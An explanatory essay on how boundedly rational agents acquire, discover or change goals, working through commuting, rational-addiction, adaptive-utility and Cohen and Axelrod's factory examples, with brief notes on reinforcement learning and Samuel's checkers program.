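# Learned and inconsistent goals in boundedly rational agents

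## What are endogenous goals, and when are goals inconsistent?

In the study of choice, an agent is anything that selects among options, such as a person, a firm, an animal, or a computer program. A goal, or objective, is an outcome the agent tries to bring about or a measure it tries to increase. Economists and decision theorists usually take an agent's goals as given and ask which option serves them best. Goals are endogenous when the agent's own experience and choices shape them. For example, someone who starts cycling to work because it is cheap has acquired a new goal if, after a year, they would miss the ride.

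An agent that learns goals from experience may acquire several that conflict. Because it learns mostly from the options it takes, its goals may also depend on which options it happened to try. We need the standard vocabulary of choice theory to say when such an agent is inconsistent and when it has merely changed.

### Preferences and utility

Mara has a new job across town and can get there by bicycle, bus or car. She wants to arrive quickly, spend little, and be in a fit state to work. A preference is a ranking of one option against another that guides her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* stresses that preferences are comparative, so Mara has one if she would rather cycle than take the bus, but not if she merely likes cycling.

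Her preferences are complete if, for any two of the options, she prefers one or considers them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers cycling to the bus and the bus to the car, she also prefers cycling to the car (and likewise for "at least as good as"). *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes these two conditions as the classical tenets of rationality. They matter because of a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences over finitely many options are complete and transitive, we can give each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number and considers options with the same number equally good. This assignment of numbers is called a utility function. The agent need not have any numbers in mind, but she chooses as if she were maximising this function.

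The proof gives each option a score equal to the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If Mara ranks cycling above the bus and the bus above the car, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. By transitivity, a better option matches or beats everything that a worse one does. The better option's count also includes itself, but the worse option's count does not include the better one, so the better option's score is strictly higher. Completeness matters because the scores rank or tie every pair, and either result would misdescribe Mara if she had never ranked that pair. Only the order of the scores matters, so 100, 7 and 1 would work as well as 3, 2 and 1.

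When outcomes are uncertain, theorists also want to assign the numbers so that the agent picks the option with the highest average score, with each outcome weighted by its probability. This requires two further conditions. One rules out any outcome being infinitely better than another. The other requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing never reverses the preference between them. All of these conditions concern an agent's judgements at a given time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* makes explicit, so they don't restrict what she prefers next year.

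Completeness is the easier of the two basic conditions to give up. Suppose Mara cannot rank a quiet half-hour of reading on the bus against fresh air on the bicycle. If she were indifferent between them, a free coffee at the bus stop would make her prefer the bus, so if she still cannot rank them with the coffee included, her preferences are incomplete. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences classifies such gaps by how they could be resolved. Some can be resolved in only one way, because the person already has a complete ranking that a little reflection or trial would uncover. Others could be resolved in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Still others can never be resolved, because the advantages of each option have no common basis for comparison.

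Losing transitivity is more serious, and losing it for strict preference is worse than losing it for indifference. The same entry gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain finds any two neighbouring cups equally good but strongly prefers the first cup to the last. Her indifference is intransitive, but she can still name a best cup. When strict preferences form a cycle, none of the options in it is best. If Mara preferred cycling to the bus, the bus to the car, and the car to cycling, she would like another option better whichever she picked. No utility function could represent her preferences, because cycling would need a higher score than itself. She would also be open to a money pump, a series of trades that she accepts one by one and that is certain to leave her worse off.

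The philosopher Donald Davidson held that transitivity is part of what "prefers" means, much as it is part of what "longer than" means. On that view, nobody has cyclic preferences, strictly speaking. But people can still choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so it is safer to define an inconsistency as a pattern of choices that no single stable ranking of the options can produce.

An agent is time-inconsistent if it makes a plan and later, with no new information, prefers to depart from it. Mara's neighbour Ines, for example, resolves every Sunday to cycle on Monday. On Monday the weather is as forecast, but she takes the car anyway. If it had rained unexpectedly, taking the car would have been a reasonable response to new information. A single lapse might also mean that she had permanently changed her mind about cycling, but she makes the same resolution again the following Sunday, which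 suggests that she hadn't.

### Bounded rationality and the second guess

So far Mara has known her options and what each would bring. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) objected that real organisms lack the information and computing power this requires. He sought a model of rational behaviour compatible with the capacities they do have. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later, but the paper already contains the idea. A boundedly rational agent chooses with limited information, memory and computation.

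Simon's main simplification was to replace the full scale of utilities with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. His example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The man would surely prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon points out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In an appendix, Simon shows that a perfectly informed seller would set each day's lowest acceptable price equal to the amount he could expect if he refused and continued optimally. To calculate that price, he would need the probabilities of the offers on all later days. A real seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

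The same device handles several goals at once. A person comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for them. Simon's agent sets a minimum standard for each and accepts an option that meets them all. Mara might require a journey that takes at most forty minutes, costs at most four pounds and keeps her mostly dry. She can apply this rule without deciding how many minutes a pound is worth. If two options pass, she takes whichever she looked at first. Simon calls each minimum standard an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so past experience already affects what the agent will accept.

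Simon's formal model does not cover how an agent learns what it likes. Near the end of the paper, he notes that experiencing consequences may change the pay-off function (his term for the utilities), because the organism "doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

James March (1978) described this omission in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*. A rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain future consequences and one about uncertain future preferences. When Mara buys a yearly bus pass, she guesses how often the bus will be late and how much she will mind by November. March observed that two decades of behavioural research had revised the theory of the first guess, and that people had come to use "bounded rationality" to mean those revisions. Work on the second guess was only beginning. March's account is fair to Simon's formal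 model, though the remark about cheese shows that Simon had seen the gap.

### Four things to keep apart

Simon's remark combines two ideas. Eating cheese may change the eater's taste, and with it her pay-off function, or it may teach her how much she already liked cheese. Both differ from learning a better means to a fixed goal, and all three differ from having inconsistent goals. The commute example shows how easily an observer could confuse them.

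Suppose Mara takes the bus at first. She values a quick bus ride at 8 and a delayed one at 0, and she thinks the bus is quick four times in five, so its expected value to her is 6.4. She values cycling at 6. In July a strike stops the buses for six weeks, and she borrows a bicycle. Why is she still cycling in September, when the buses are running again?

She may have learned something about means while her goals stayed the same. Perhaps talk at the office has convinced her that the bus is quick only three times in five. Its average then drops to 4.8, and cycling wins with an unchanged 6.

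She may instead have found out what she already liked. Cycling would have been worth 7 to her from the first morning, and her 6 was a bad guess. *Preference Discovery*, *Preference Discovery*

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott discussed the possibility that people don't know their tastes until they have consumed the thing in question, according to an experimental paper named after the idea.

Or her goals may really have changed. In that case, cycling was worth 6 to her on the first morning, as she had guessed, and six weeks of riding raised its value to 7. She now wants the ride for its own sake, which she did not in June.

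Mara ends up cycling in all three stories. If the bus company now convinces her that four buses in five are quick again, the Mara who had only learned about means goes back to the bus, since its 6.4 is higher than the bicycle's 6. The other two keep cycling. Those two are harder to tell apart, because they make the same choices from September onwards. We would have to know how much she enjoyed the early rides, and even that might not settle it, since she was also getting fitter, which changes what a ride is like. If Mara had never ranked the bicycle against the bus, and either ranking could have formed, then she neither discovered a hidden taste nor changed an old one. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, discusses what a change of preference is and whether decision theory can accommodate it.

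Goals can be inconsistent even if they never change. Suppose Tom prefers cycling to the bus, the bus to the car, and the car to cycling, because a different feature of the journey decides each comparison. He has chosen this way for ten years, his tastes haven't changed, and he has nothing left to learn about the journey. Yet no ranking of the three options fits his choices at any point in those years.

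In the version where her goals changed, Mara is his opposite. In June she ranked the bus first, cycling second and the car third. In September she ranks cycling first, the bus second and the car third. Each ranking is complete and transitive, and each has its own utility function. Someone who pooled her choices from the whole year would find that she chose the bus over the bicycle and also the bicycle over the bus, and might call her irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality warns against inferring that a person's preferences conflict at one time because they differ between two times, a mistake it finds in much of the experimental evidence for intransitive preferences. To show that someone's preferences are inconsistent at one time, an experimenter has to compare choices made while the person's goals and information stayed the same.

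### How early experience can persist

Without the strike, Mara might still be taking the bus. A process is path dependent when its final state depends on early events or on the order of events. A pattern is entrenched when it persists because the behaviour it produces keeps generating experience that supports it, or prevents experience that would contradict it. Both can apply to Mara. Cycling keeps her fit, which keeps the ride pleasant, and while she cycles she does not find out first-hand whether the bus has improved.

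Path dependence and entrenchment often occur together, but neither implies the other. If Mara had signed a two-year parking contract on her first day, her driving would be path-dependent but not entrenched, because the contract would keep her driving, not her experience of it. If every newcomer ended up cycling, whatever they tried first, and kept cycling because it kept them fit, the habit would be entrenched but not path-dependent.

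An inconsistency can also become entrenched. Ines takes the car every Monday, so she never gets fit enough to want to ride on a Monday morning, and the next Sunday's resolution to cycle fails like the last. Cycling for a month might end the conflict, but her own choices prevent her from doing so.

A similar trap can arise in reinforcement learning, a method of training computer programs by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. Suppose a program picks Mara's transport each morning, and its reward is minus the journey time in minutes. In one simple design, it keeps an estimate of the reward for each option and, after each trip, moves the estimate for the option it used a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. Let the estimates for the bicycle and the bus both start at −30.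 On the first day the program picks the bus, which breaks down and takes 60 minutes, so the estimate for the bus falls to −33. If the program always picks the option with the highest estimate, it now picks the bicycle. Each ride takes 25 minutes, so the bicycle's estimate climbs towards −25, and the program never tries the bus again, even if the bus normally takes 20 minutes. Designers guard against this by making the program explore, for instance by sometimes picking at random.

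The designer chooses the reward as a training signal, but the trained program may pursue something else in new situations. In this example, the reward stays the same throughout. At every moment, the program's estimates rank the options in a complete and transitive order. The program switches from bus to bicycle because of what it learned about means from one unlucky morning.

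## Can fixed preferences explain changes in choice?

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that when someone's choices change, economists should look for a change in prices, income, information or skill, not a change of goal. We explained the program's switch to the bicycle in much the same way. The title is the old saying that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason that we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. Most people take the saying to mean that argument has to stop once two people turn out to want different things.

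They admitted that nobody can prove this directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains. They objected that an economist can account for anything after the fact by invoking a change of taste, which offers "endless degrees of freedom". An explanation based on prices can turn out to be wrong, because it has to respect the rule that people buy less of a thing when its price rises.

### Why a listener comes to want more music

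The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music a person hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this apparent change in taste with fixed preferences. They argue that people value listening for the music appreciation it produces, not for its own sake. A listener produces appreciation from time and skill, and she builds the skill by listening. Her utility is an unchanging function of the amount of appreciation and the amount of everything else.

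Stigler and Becker call the cost of appreciating music its shadow price. This is the value of the time a listener needs for one unit of appreciation, minus the value of the time that unit will save her later by adding to her skill. Suppose an hour of her time is worth £12. As a novice, she needs a full hour for one unit, and what she learns will save her £3 worth of time in future, so the shadow price is £9. Years later, she needs only half an hour, which costs £6. She has fewer years left to use what she learns, so the saving is only £1 and the shadow price is £5. She now wants more music because appreciation has become cheaper, just as she would buy more apples if their price fell.

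Unlike "her taste grew", this account implies that her appreciation rises with experience but her hours of listening may not. Each unit of appreciation now takes half the time, so her hours go up only if she more than doubles the number of units. The people who spend more and more time on music should therefore be those whose demand for appreciation rises strongly when each unit takes less time.

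Heroin has the opposite effect. In Stigler and Becker's account, the drug gives the user euphoria, and each experience of euphoria makes it harder to produce later. The shadow price of euphoria therefore rises, and the user settles for less of it. But if he is unwilling to give up much euphoria, he needs more heroin to get even that smaller amount. Stigler and Becker conclude that insensitivity to price causes addiction, rather than resulting from it as people usually suppose.

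### A habit formed with full foresight

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) turned this idea into a model of a person's consumption over her whole life. Her utility at each moment depends on her consumption of the addictive good (*c*), her consumption of everything else (*y*), and a stock of past consumption of the addictive good (*S*). Consuming the good adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock fades in each unit of time, so in the simplest case *S* changes at the rate *c* − δ*S*. She chooses the path that maximises her total lifetime utility within her budget, discounting future utility at a constant rate σ. She knows how today's consumption will affect her later, so the full price of the addictive good is its market price plus the value of any future harm, or minus the value of any future benefit.

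A small example shows how such a person can form a habit. The stock is just whether Leo smoked in the previous period. Each period lasts five years, and Leo values utility in the next period at 0.6 of utility now, a discount of about 10 per cent a year. He lives forever, which Becker and Murphy also assume to simplify the mathematics. His utility in one period is as follows.

| | Smokes now | Does not smoke now |
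|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last period | 120 | 100 |
| Smoked last period | 80 | 40 |

Past smoking makes Leo worse off whatever he does now. It also increases what he gains from smoking now, since it adds 40 to his utility if he smoked last period and 20 if he didn't.

If Leo has never smoked and never starts, he gets 100 in every period, which is worth 250 today (100 + 60 + 36 and so on). If he starts and keeps smoking, he gets 120 now and 80 in each later period, which is worth 240, so he doesn't start. If he already smokes, continuing is worth 200. Quitting is worth 190 (40 for one period, then the non-smoker's 250 discounted to 150), so he keeps smoking.

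Now suppose Leo has never smoked and goes through a divorce. For that one period, not smoking is worth only 50 to him and smoking is worth 85. Not smoking gives 50 + 150 = 200, while starting gives 85 + 120 = 205. He starts, knowing that he will still be smoking when the stress is over. Becker and Murphy apply this reasoning to soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam. Most quit after returning to the United States, but many did not.

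The same man with the same table would never have smoked without the divorce, so his smoking is path dependent. It is also entrenched, because each period of smoking makes the next more attractive. Yet he has one utility function throughout and changes his plans only when he gets new information.

Leo's own experience changed how he ranks smoking against not smoking, so that preference is endogenous, but his utility function over whole histories stayed the same. Becker and Murphy therefore accept that experience alters what people choose or crave, and claim that a single function, which the person knows, governs those changes.

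In the general model, past consumption raises present consumption when (σ + 2δ)*a* > *b*. Here *a* is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more now, and *b* is the amount by which it makes the next addition to the stock more harmful. Impatience raises the left-hand side, so impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions. If Leo gave the next period a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.6, he would not start smoking during the divorce, and he would quit if he already smoked.

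When *a* is large enough, moderate use becomes unstable. A person slightly above a threshold drifts towards heavy use, and a person slightly below it drifts towards none. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why people who end strong addictions tend to do so abruptly.

Unlike Ines, who breaks her Sunday resolutions, Leo discounts at a constant rate, so a plan that looks best to him today will still look best tomorrow unless something unexpected happens. Many smokers say they want to stop but can't. Becker and Murphy compare them to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and who will marry once they find a way to make the long-term gain outweigh the short-term loss. Some smokers may well be like that. But Leo expects to agree with his own later decisions, so he would never pay a friend to lock his cigarettes away, and the model doesn't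 fit a smoker who does.

### Finding out what one already liked

Simon's cheese eater had to find out what she liked, unlike Leo, who knows his table by heart. Cyert and DeGroot had worked on a theory for this case since the 1970s and developed it in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987). In their theory, a person is uncertain about her own utility function. She predicts how much she will enjoy an option, compares the prediction with what she felt, and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

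Suppose Mara thinks cycling is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7 to her. Her estimate is the average, 6, so she prefers the bus, which is worth 6.4 to her. If cycling is worth 7, she will find four rides in five pleasant, and if it is worth 5, two in five. A pleasant ride is therefore twice as likely if cycling is worth 7, so after one such ride the odds are two to one that it is, and her estimate rises to about 6.3. After two, the odds are four to one and her estimate is 6.6, so she now prefers cycling, even though her tastes haven't changed.

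Under the theory, Mara also has a reason to try the bicycle while she still expects to like it less. Suppose one ride would show her which she prefers. She expects to lose 0.4 on that ride, the difference between 6.4 and 6. But she has an even chance of learning that cycling beats the bus by 0.6, an average gain of 0.3 on every later journey, so the trial is worthwhile if she has at least two journeys left after it. Cyert and DeGroot describe such exploration as an investment that yields information. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, remarked that the theory had received little attention since they introduced it, though experimenters have tested the broader idea that people discover their tastes by consuming.

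### What the assumption buys

Economists value fixed preferences mainly because they lead to predictions. Suppose that during Leo's divorce the government announces a tax that, from next period on, will make smoking worth 10 less to him per period. Today's price doesn't change, but Leo can see that under the tax he would quit next period, so being a smoker then would be worth 190 instead of 200. Starting now is then worth 85 + 114 = 199. Not smoking is still worth 200, so he doesn't start. A short-sighted Leo would compare 85 with 50 and start anyway. Becker and Murphy proposed this response to future prices as a major way to distinguish rational addiction from myopic habit.

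Early tests gave their prediction some support. According to *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, the first studies to find a response to future prices had very fragile results. The same paper presents a cleaner test, using monthly cigarette data and state tax rises that had passed but not yet taken effect. Consumption dropped after the announcements. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones. Becker and Murphy pointed to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. By one estimate, Americans cut their cigarette consumption per head by 34 per cent within eleven years.

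These findings count against the idea that smokers ignore the future, but they don't show that tastes are fixed. A smoker who knows her tastes will change would also react to a tax that hasn't started yet. So might someone like Ines, if she had learned to predict her own behavior on Mondays. The price test detects foresight, which is compatible with both fixed and changing tastes.

The assumption that preferences are fixed also yields predictions about custom. When circumstances change permanently, young people usually adapt more than old people. Stigler and Becker explain this while giving both groups the same preferences. Learning new ways takes time and effort, and older people have fewer years left to benefit from what they learn. The more common explanation is that old people are set in their ways.

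A fixed utility function also gives us a stable standard of welfare. If a policy changes how much Leo smokes, we can ask whether his total utility has gone up, using the same function before and after. If his function changed with the policy, we would have to decide which one to use. In Becker and Murphy's model, someone who foresees the harm and takes the drug anyway would be worse off if others prevented him. The model therefore implies that the government should regulate addictive goods only for the harm that users do to other people. This strong conclusion depends on users having foreseen the harm to themselves.

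Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, object to using consistent preferences as the standard of rationality at all. Someone who is still working out what she wants may look irrational at a given moment, even though nothing is wrong with how she is doing so. Cyert and DeGroot's theory allows a partial reply, because a learner's true utility function can serve as the standard before she knows it.

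A welfare standard doesn't strictly require fixed preferences. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) considers people whose preferences adapt, which roughly means that they come to favour what they already have. It proves that, under some technical conditions, if such a person goes through a series of changes that are each an improvement by her preferences at the time, she will never return to where she began. We can then score her situations much as a utility function would.

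### Hidden stocks, foresight and institutions

We can't observe Leo's stock of past smoking as we can the price of cigarettes. If Mara keeps cycling, we can say that she has built up cycling capital, and if she stops, we can say that it has worn away. A commentary in Mises Daily accused Stigler and Becker of defining changes in taste out of existence in this way. Stigler and Becker had themselves complained that explaining behavior by changes in taste allows endless degrees of freedom, and the same objection applies to their own explanation.

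Becker and Murphy anticipated the charge and answered that "more than language is involved". In their model, a person consumes more today if she expects events to raise her consumption later. In rival models, different personalities fight for control of one person, and the one that wants to quit tries to restrict the other's choices. These differences in predicted behaviour support Becker and Murphy's particular model, which specifies a stock and assumes foresight, but not the general claim that a fixed function explains every change in choice.

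Payments for vaccination show how easily a defender of fixed preferences can avoid a test of the claim. Sethi, in *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences*, reports that modest cash payments raised vaccination rates in Sweden, while a randomised trial in the United States found negative effects among people who were hesitant about the vaccine. The simplest account, in which people respond only to the payment, predicts a rise in both places. A defender could say that the money made hesitant people suspect the vaccine was risky, which changed their beliefs but not their tastes. That may be right, but it is a guess until someone asks them what they believed.

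March had a more practical complaint, that the theory gives no guidance to a person who has to choose. Heifetz and Minelli (2014), in *Aspiration Traps*, trace this difficulty to Becker's assumption that a person understands every effect of her choices on her later tastes before she acts. This is hard to believe of someone choosing an education or leaving a remote farm for a city, and if she doesn't understand those effects, she can't use the theory to decide. Day, in *Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing*, goes further and suggests that fully optimal behaviour over time is impossible in principle.

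Defenders can reply that the theory is meant to predict behaviour, and that an economist may forecast cigarette sales quite well even if no smoker does the calculations it describes. Stigler and Becker also allow that deciding takes effort, and they treat habit as a sensible way to save it. Cyert and DeGroot advise trying things early. These replies seem a fair answer to March for purchases that people repeat every week. But people have no chance to practise a choice they make only once, such as a profession, so the assumption of foresight has little to support it there.

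Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, argued that the fixed-preference view leaves out how markets, firms and schools influence what people value. He says institutions affect how people see a choice, whether they do something for a reward or for its own sake, which norms survive, what tasks people do each day, and whom the young learn from. He cites Robert Edgerton's study of farming and herding peoples, which found that farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes. A person's own livelihood therefore did not fully explain their values. If policies can change preferences as well as prices, an economist who holds preferences fixed will mispredict the effects of those policies.

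Becker's *Accounting for Tastes* (1996) can explain Edgerton's finding with fixed preferences. It assumes that people accumulate social capital from other people's influence, as well as personal capital from their own past. A farmer who lives among herders then has the same underlying tastes as any other farmer but a different stock of social capital. This explanation requires one more quantity that nobody has measured. Bowles grants that fixed preferences provide a common framework and a barrier to ad hoc explanation. He denies only that they are realistic, and he concedes that little of his own evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic.

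### An observation that would separate the views

Bowles suggests that a changed preference, unlike a changed incentive, should show up in situations other than the one that produced it. He describes experiments in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. The participants' attitudes to family and way of life shifted, though the experimenters never mentioned either. This is some evidence that preferences changed, but the experimenters measured attitudes, not choices, and Bowles says we don't know how long acquired traits persist once the original setting is gone. Working in a group may also have taught the participants something about how well groups work, so new information could explain the shift without a change in preferences.

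The fixed-preference view would be hard to defend if someone's choices changed permanently even though she had learned nothing new about the options, including how much she would enjoy them, and no relevant skill or stock had changed. Psychologists have come close to testing for this in experiments on whether merely choosing an option makes a person like it more.

To run the experiment with commuters, researchers could recruit people who already know both the bus and the bicycle well, and have a random half of them cycle for six weeks. Everyone would then stay off bicycles until their fitness and riding skill returned to their starting levels. If half of the effect of past riding fades each month, less than 2 per cent of it is left after six months. Everyone would then choose between the bus and the bicycle, with the same fares, journey times and information.

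The two sides would have to agree beforehand on which stocks matter and how fast they fade. Otherwise, a defender could always add another stock after seeing the result. If the people who had cycled still chose the bicycle more often, Stigler and Becker's account would have failed on its own terms. If the two groups chose alike, there would be no lasting change of taste to explain.

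## How can learning change what a bounded agent wants?

An agent who knows exactly how her actions produce results gains nothing from a change of goal. If she wants output, wanting something else as well can only reduce it. Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod showed in *Coping with Complexity* (1984) that a change of goal can help her when her beliefs are wrong. In their model of a factory, a manager who comes to value production work for its own sake can end up with more output than one who only ever cares about output.

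### A mistake that more data does not correct

The manager divides a fixed number of labour hours between production and maintenance. Let *x* be the amount of production work and *y* the output. She believes that *y* = −*x*² + *bx*, so she expects extra production work to raise output up to a point and then lower it, with the best *x* at half of *b*. She doesn't know *b*, so after each period she works out which *b* would explain the output she got and sets the next *x* to half of that.

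Someone is stealing from the factory. The true relation is *y* = −*x*² + *bx* + *c*, where *c* is negative. She has never considered theft, so she attributes the missing output to a low *b*.

Suppose *b* is 10 and *c* is −12. (The equations are Cohen and Axelrod's, but these numbers are only an illustration.) She starts with *x* = 6 and gets an output of 12. Her formula gives 12 only if *b* is 8, so she moves to *x* = 4 and expects 16. She gets 12 again. Now only *b* = 7 fits, so she moves to 3.5. Her estimate of *b* is always 10 − 12/*x*, and she takes half of it, so

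next *x* = 5 − 6/*x*.

This gives 6, 4, 3.5, 3.29 and so on, and settles at 3. At 3, her estimate of *b* is 6, and she expects an output of 9 and gets 9. Five units of production work would yield 13, but she believes they would yield 5, so she has no reason to try them.

The manager's beliefs are a misspecified model, meaning that they leave out something real, so she can't reach the truth by updating within them. Cyert and DeGroot's learner, who was unsure how much she liked cycling, could reach it, because one of the possibilities she considered was true and more rides would give her evidence for it. The manager can run her factory at *x* = 3 for twenty years, and each year's results will confirm that *b* is 6. Her mistake is therefore entrenched, but it isn't path dependent, since she ends at 3 from any starting point above 2.

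A slightly larger theft does much more damage. If *c* is −13, her results and her estimate don't agree at any *x*. She cuts production work every period and has almost stopped by period 14, although *x* = 5 would still yield 12. In general, she can settle on an *x* only if the theft is no larger than *b*²/8, although the factory could still produce something with a theft of almost twice that.

### Coming to value the work

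If the manager can also come to care about production work itself, her utility is *y* + *wx*, where *w* is the value she places on each unit of *x* and starts at 0. Given her current estimate of *b*, her best choice of *x* is (*b* + *w*)/2, so when *w* is positive she does more production work than she would if she cared only about output.

After each period, she compares what she got with what she expected. Cohen and Axelrod call the difference surprise, and write it *D*. The weight then changes by this rule:

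new *w* = old *w* + (*x* − previous *x*)/|*x*| × *D*/*x*.

The first fraction is the relative change in production work, and the second is the surprise per unit of it. When the manager goes from 6 to 4, the first fraction is −2/4, or −0.5. She expected 16 and got 12, so the surprise is −4, or −1 per unit. The product is +0.5. She did less production work and things went worse than she expected, so she comes to value production work more. Her next choice is 3.75 instead of 3.5. The later changes in *w* are tiny, because her choices and her surprises both shrink. Different first choices lead to these results:

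| First *x* | Final output if *w* stays at 0 | Final *w* | Final *x* | Final output if *w* changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.52 | 3.58 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.95 | 4.70 | 12.9 |
| 20 | 9 | 6.63 | 7.52 | 6.7 |

The managers who start at 6 and at 10 have the same factory, formula and initial values. They differ only in their first guess, yet one ends up valuing production work almost four times as much as the other. The manager who starts at 10 makes a bigger first cut, to 4.4, and is more disappointed, so her weight rises by 1.94 in a single step. Once each manager settles, her output matches her prediction, so her weight stops changing. If their values had stayed fixed, both would have ended at *x* = 3, so the lasting difference comes entirely from the change in values.

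Neither manager is inconsistent at any point. Someone who knew only their final choices might suppose that they had always had different tastes.

### Surprise, context and drag

Cohen and Axelrod's rule pushes the weight in a useful direction, even though the manager has no idea what her formula leaves out, because it uses surprise and context sensitivity. A surprise signals that something in her picture of the factory is wrong, and its effect on the weight depends on what she had just done. A disappointment after a cut in production work raises the weight, while the same disappointment after an increase would lower it. In effect, she is checking whether more production work goes with better results than she expected.

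In this factory it always does. If we put the true output into the rule, surprise per unit of work comes to 12/(previous *x*) − 12/*x*, which is positive when the manager has increased *x* and negative when she has cut it. So the two fractions in the rule have the same sign, and the weight can only rise. That is the right direction, because overlooking theft makes her do too little production work. If the overlooked constant were +12, say because a supplier delivered free parts every month, she would do too much, and the same algebra shows that her weight could only fall.

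The remaining ingredient is drag, which limits how far one surprise can move her values. The two divisions by *x* in the rule provide much of this drag. Without them, the weight would change by the cut in *x* times the whole surprise. The manager who starts at 6 would then reach a weight of 8 after one step, 45 after two and 627 after three. She would choose more and more production work, far past the point where output turns negative, and each jump would produce another large surprise that pushed the weight higher. An interactive notebook that reconstructs the model in code, also titled *coping with complexity*, explains that the equation takes this form so that surprise plays a significant part but preferences don't run away.

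Even with drag, the rule can overshoot, as it does for the manager who starts at 20. The ideal weight in this factory is 2.4, which would bring her to *x* = 5. Any weight between 0 and about 5.7 gives more output than 9. She ends up in that range if she starts between 3 and roughly 18.

### Better by whose standard?

A manager who has come to love production work gets extra utility from every unit of it. If we judged this change in her preferences by her new utility function alone, it would look like an improvement almost regardless of what happened to the factory. Cohen and Axelrod therefore asked whether the outcome was better by both the old function and the new one.

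The manager who starts at 6 passes both tests. By her old function, which counts only output, she has 11.0 instead of 9. By her new function, she has 12.8 instead of the 10.5 she would have had if she had kept working at *x* = 3. The manager who starts at 20 shows why both tests matter. She would say she was delighted with the change, because her new function assigns 56.5 to her present situation and only 28.9 to the old resting point. But her output has fallen by a quarter, so she is worse off by her old function.

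This double test partly answers the worry about welfare that fixed preferences were meant to avoid. We don't have to choose between the two functions when they agree, but the test gives us no way to choose when they disagree, as they do after the start at 20.

Cohen and Axelrod ran the model with many starting values, and the manager with changing values did better in a large number of them. According to *coping with complexity*, success depends on the size of the theft relative to the initial *x*. In the notebook's runs, with *b* at 100 and thefts from 0 to 1,000, the manager with changing values also did better, but only somewhat. With *b* at 50, the results become implausible, as we would expect, because the limit of *b*²/8 is then about 312 and many of the thefts exceed it.

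In this factory, finding a better formula would help the manager more than any change of values. She got 12 at both *x* = 6 and *x* = 4. If she had allowed for a constant loss, those two results would have told her that *b* is 10 and *c* is −12, and she could have chosen *x* = 5 in the third period. But we know which term is missing here. A real manager could be overlooking many different things, and two observations would fit most of them. The weight on production work can help her without her having to guess which one it is. However, Cohen and Axelrod's case has only one missing constant and one activity to value, and it is much less clear that the method would cope with many errors that affect her choices in different directions.

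### The checkers program behind the idea

Cohen and Axelrod owed part of the idea to a computer program that played checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program learned. The aim of the game is to leave the opponent unable to move, but Samuel estimated that following every line of play to the end would take a computer about 10²¹ centuries. The program instead looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side.

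Samuel described the features with small weights as intermediate goals. A good position makes the program likely to win a piece later, and an advantage in pieces makes it likely to win the game. The program adjusted the weights itself to reduce the difference between its immediate score for a position and the score it reached by looking further ahead. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of play.

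The weight the manager puts on production work has the same role as one of these intermediate goals. She can't trace all the consequences of her choices, so she values something she can see. In both cases, a discrepancy between two assessments drives the learning.

Samuel fixed the sign of the term for piece advantage instead of letting the program learn it, so having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. If the sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and experience would only make it better at losing them. Similarly, in the factory model, output always counts positively in the manager's utility, and only the weight on production work can change.

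A weighted sum also turned out to be a poor way to combine the intermediate goals. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced it with a table-based method that he judged much superior, though the program still couldn't outplay checkers masters.

### A new goal or a rule of thumb?

Samuel's intermediate goals served a fixed aim, which was to win. We could read the manager's weight in the same way. On this reading, she still wants only output and has learned a rule of thumb, which is to do a bit more production work than the formula recommends. A weight of 1.95 adds 0.97 to *x*, and a manager who followed the rule "add 0.97" would make the same choices, so we can't tell from anything she does in the factory which description is right.

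Suppose we told her about the theft. If she wanted only output, she would drop the rule and choose *x* = 5. If she really valued production work at 1.95, she would choose 5.97, and her output would fall from 12.9 to about 12.0. Her taste for production had been making up for her mistake, so it would make her overshoot once the mistake was corrected.

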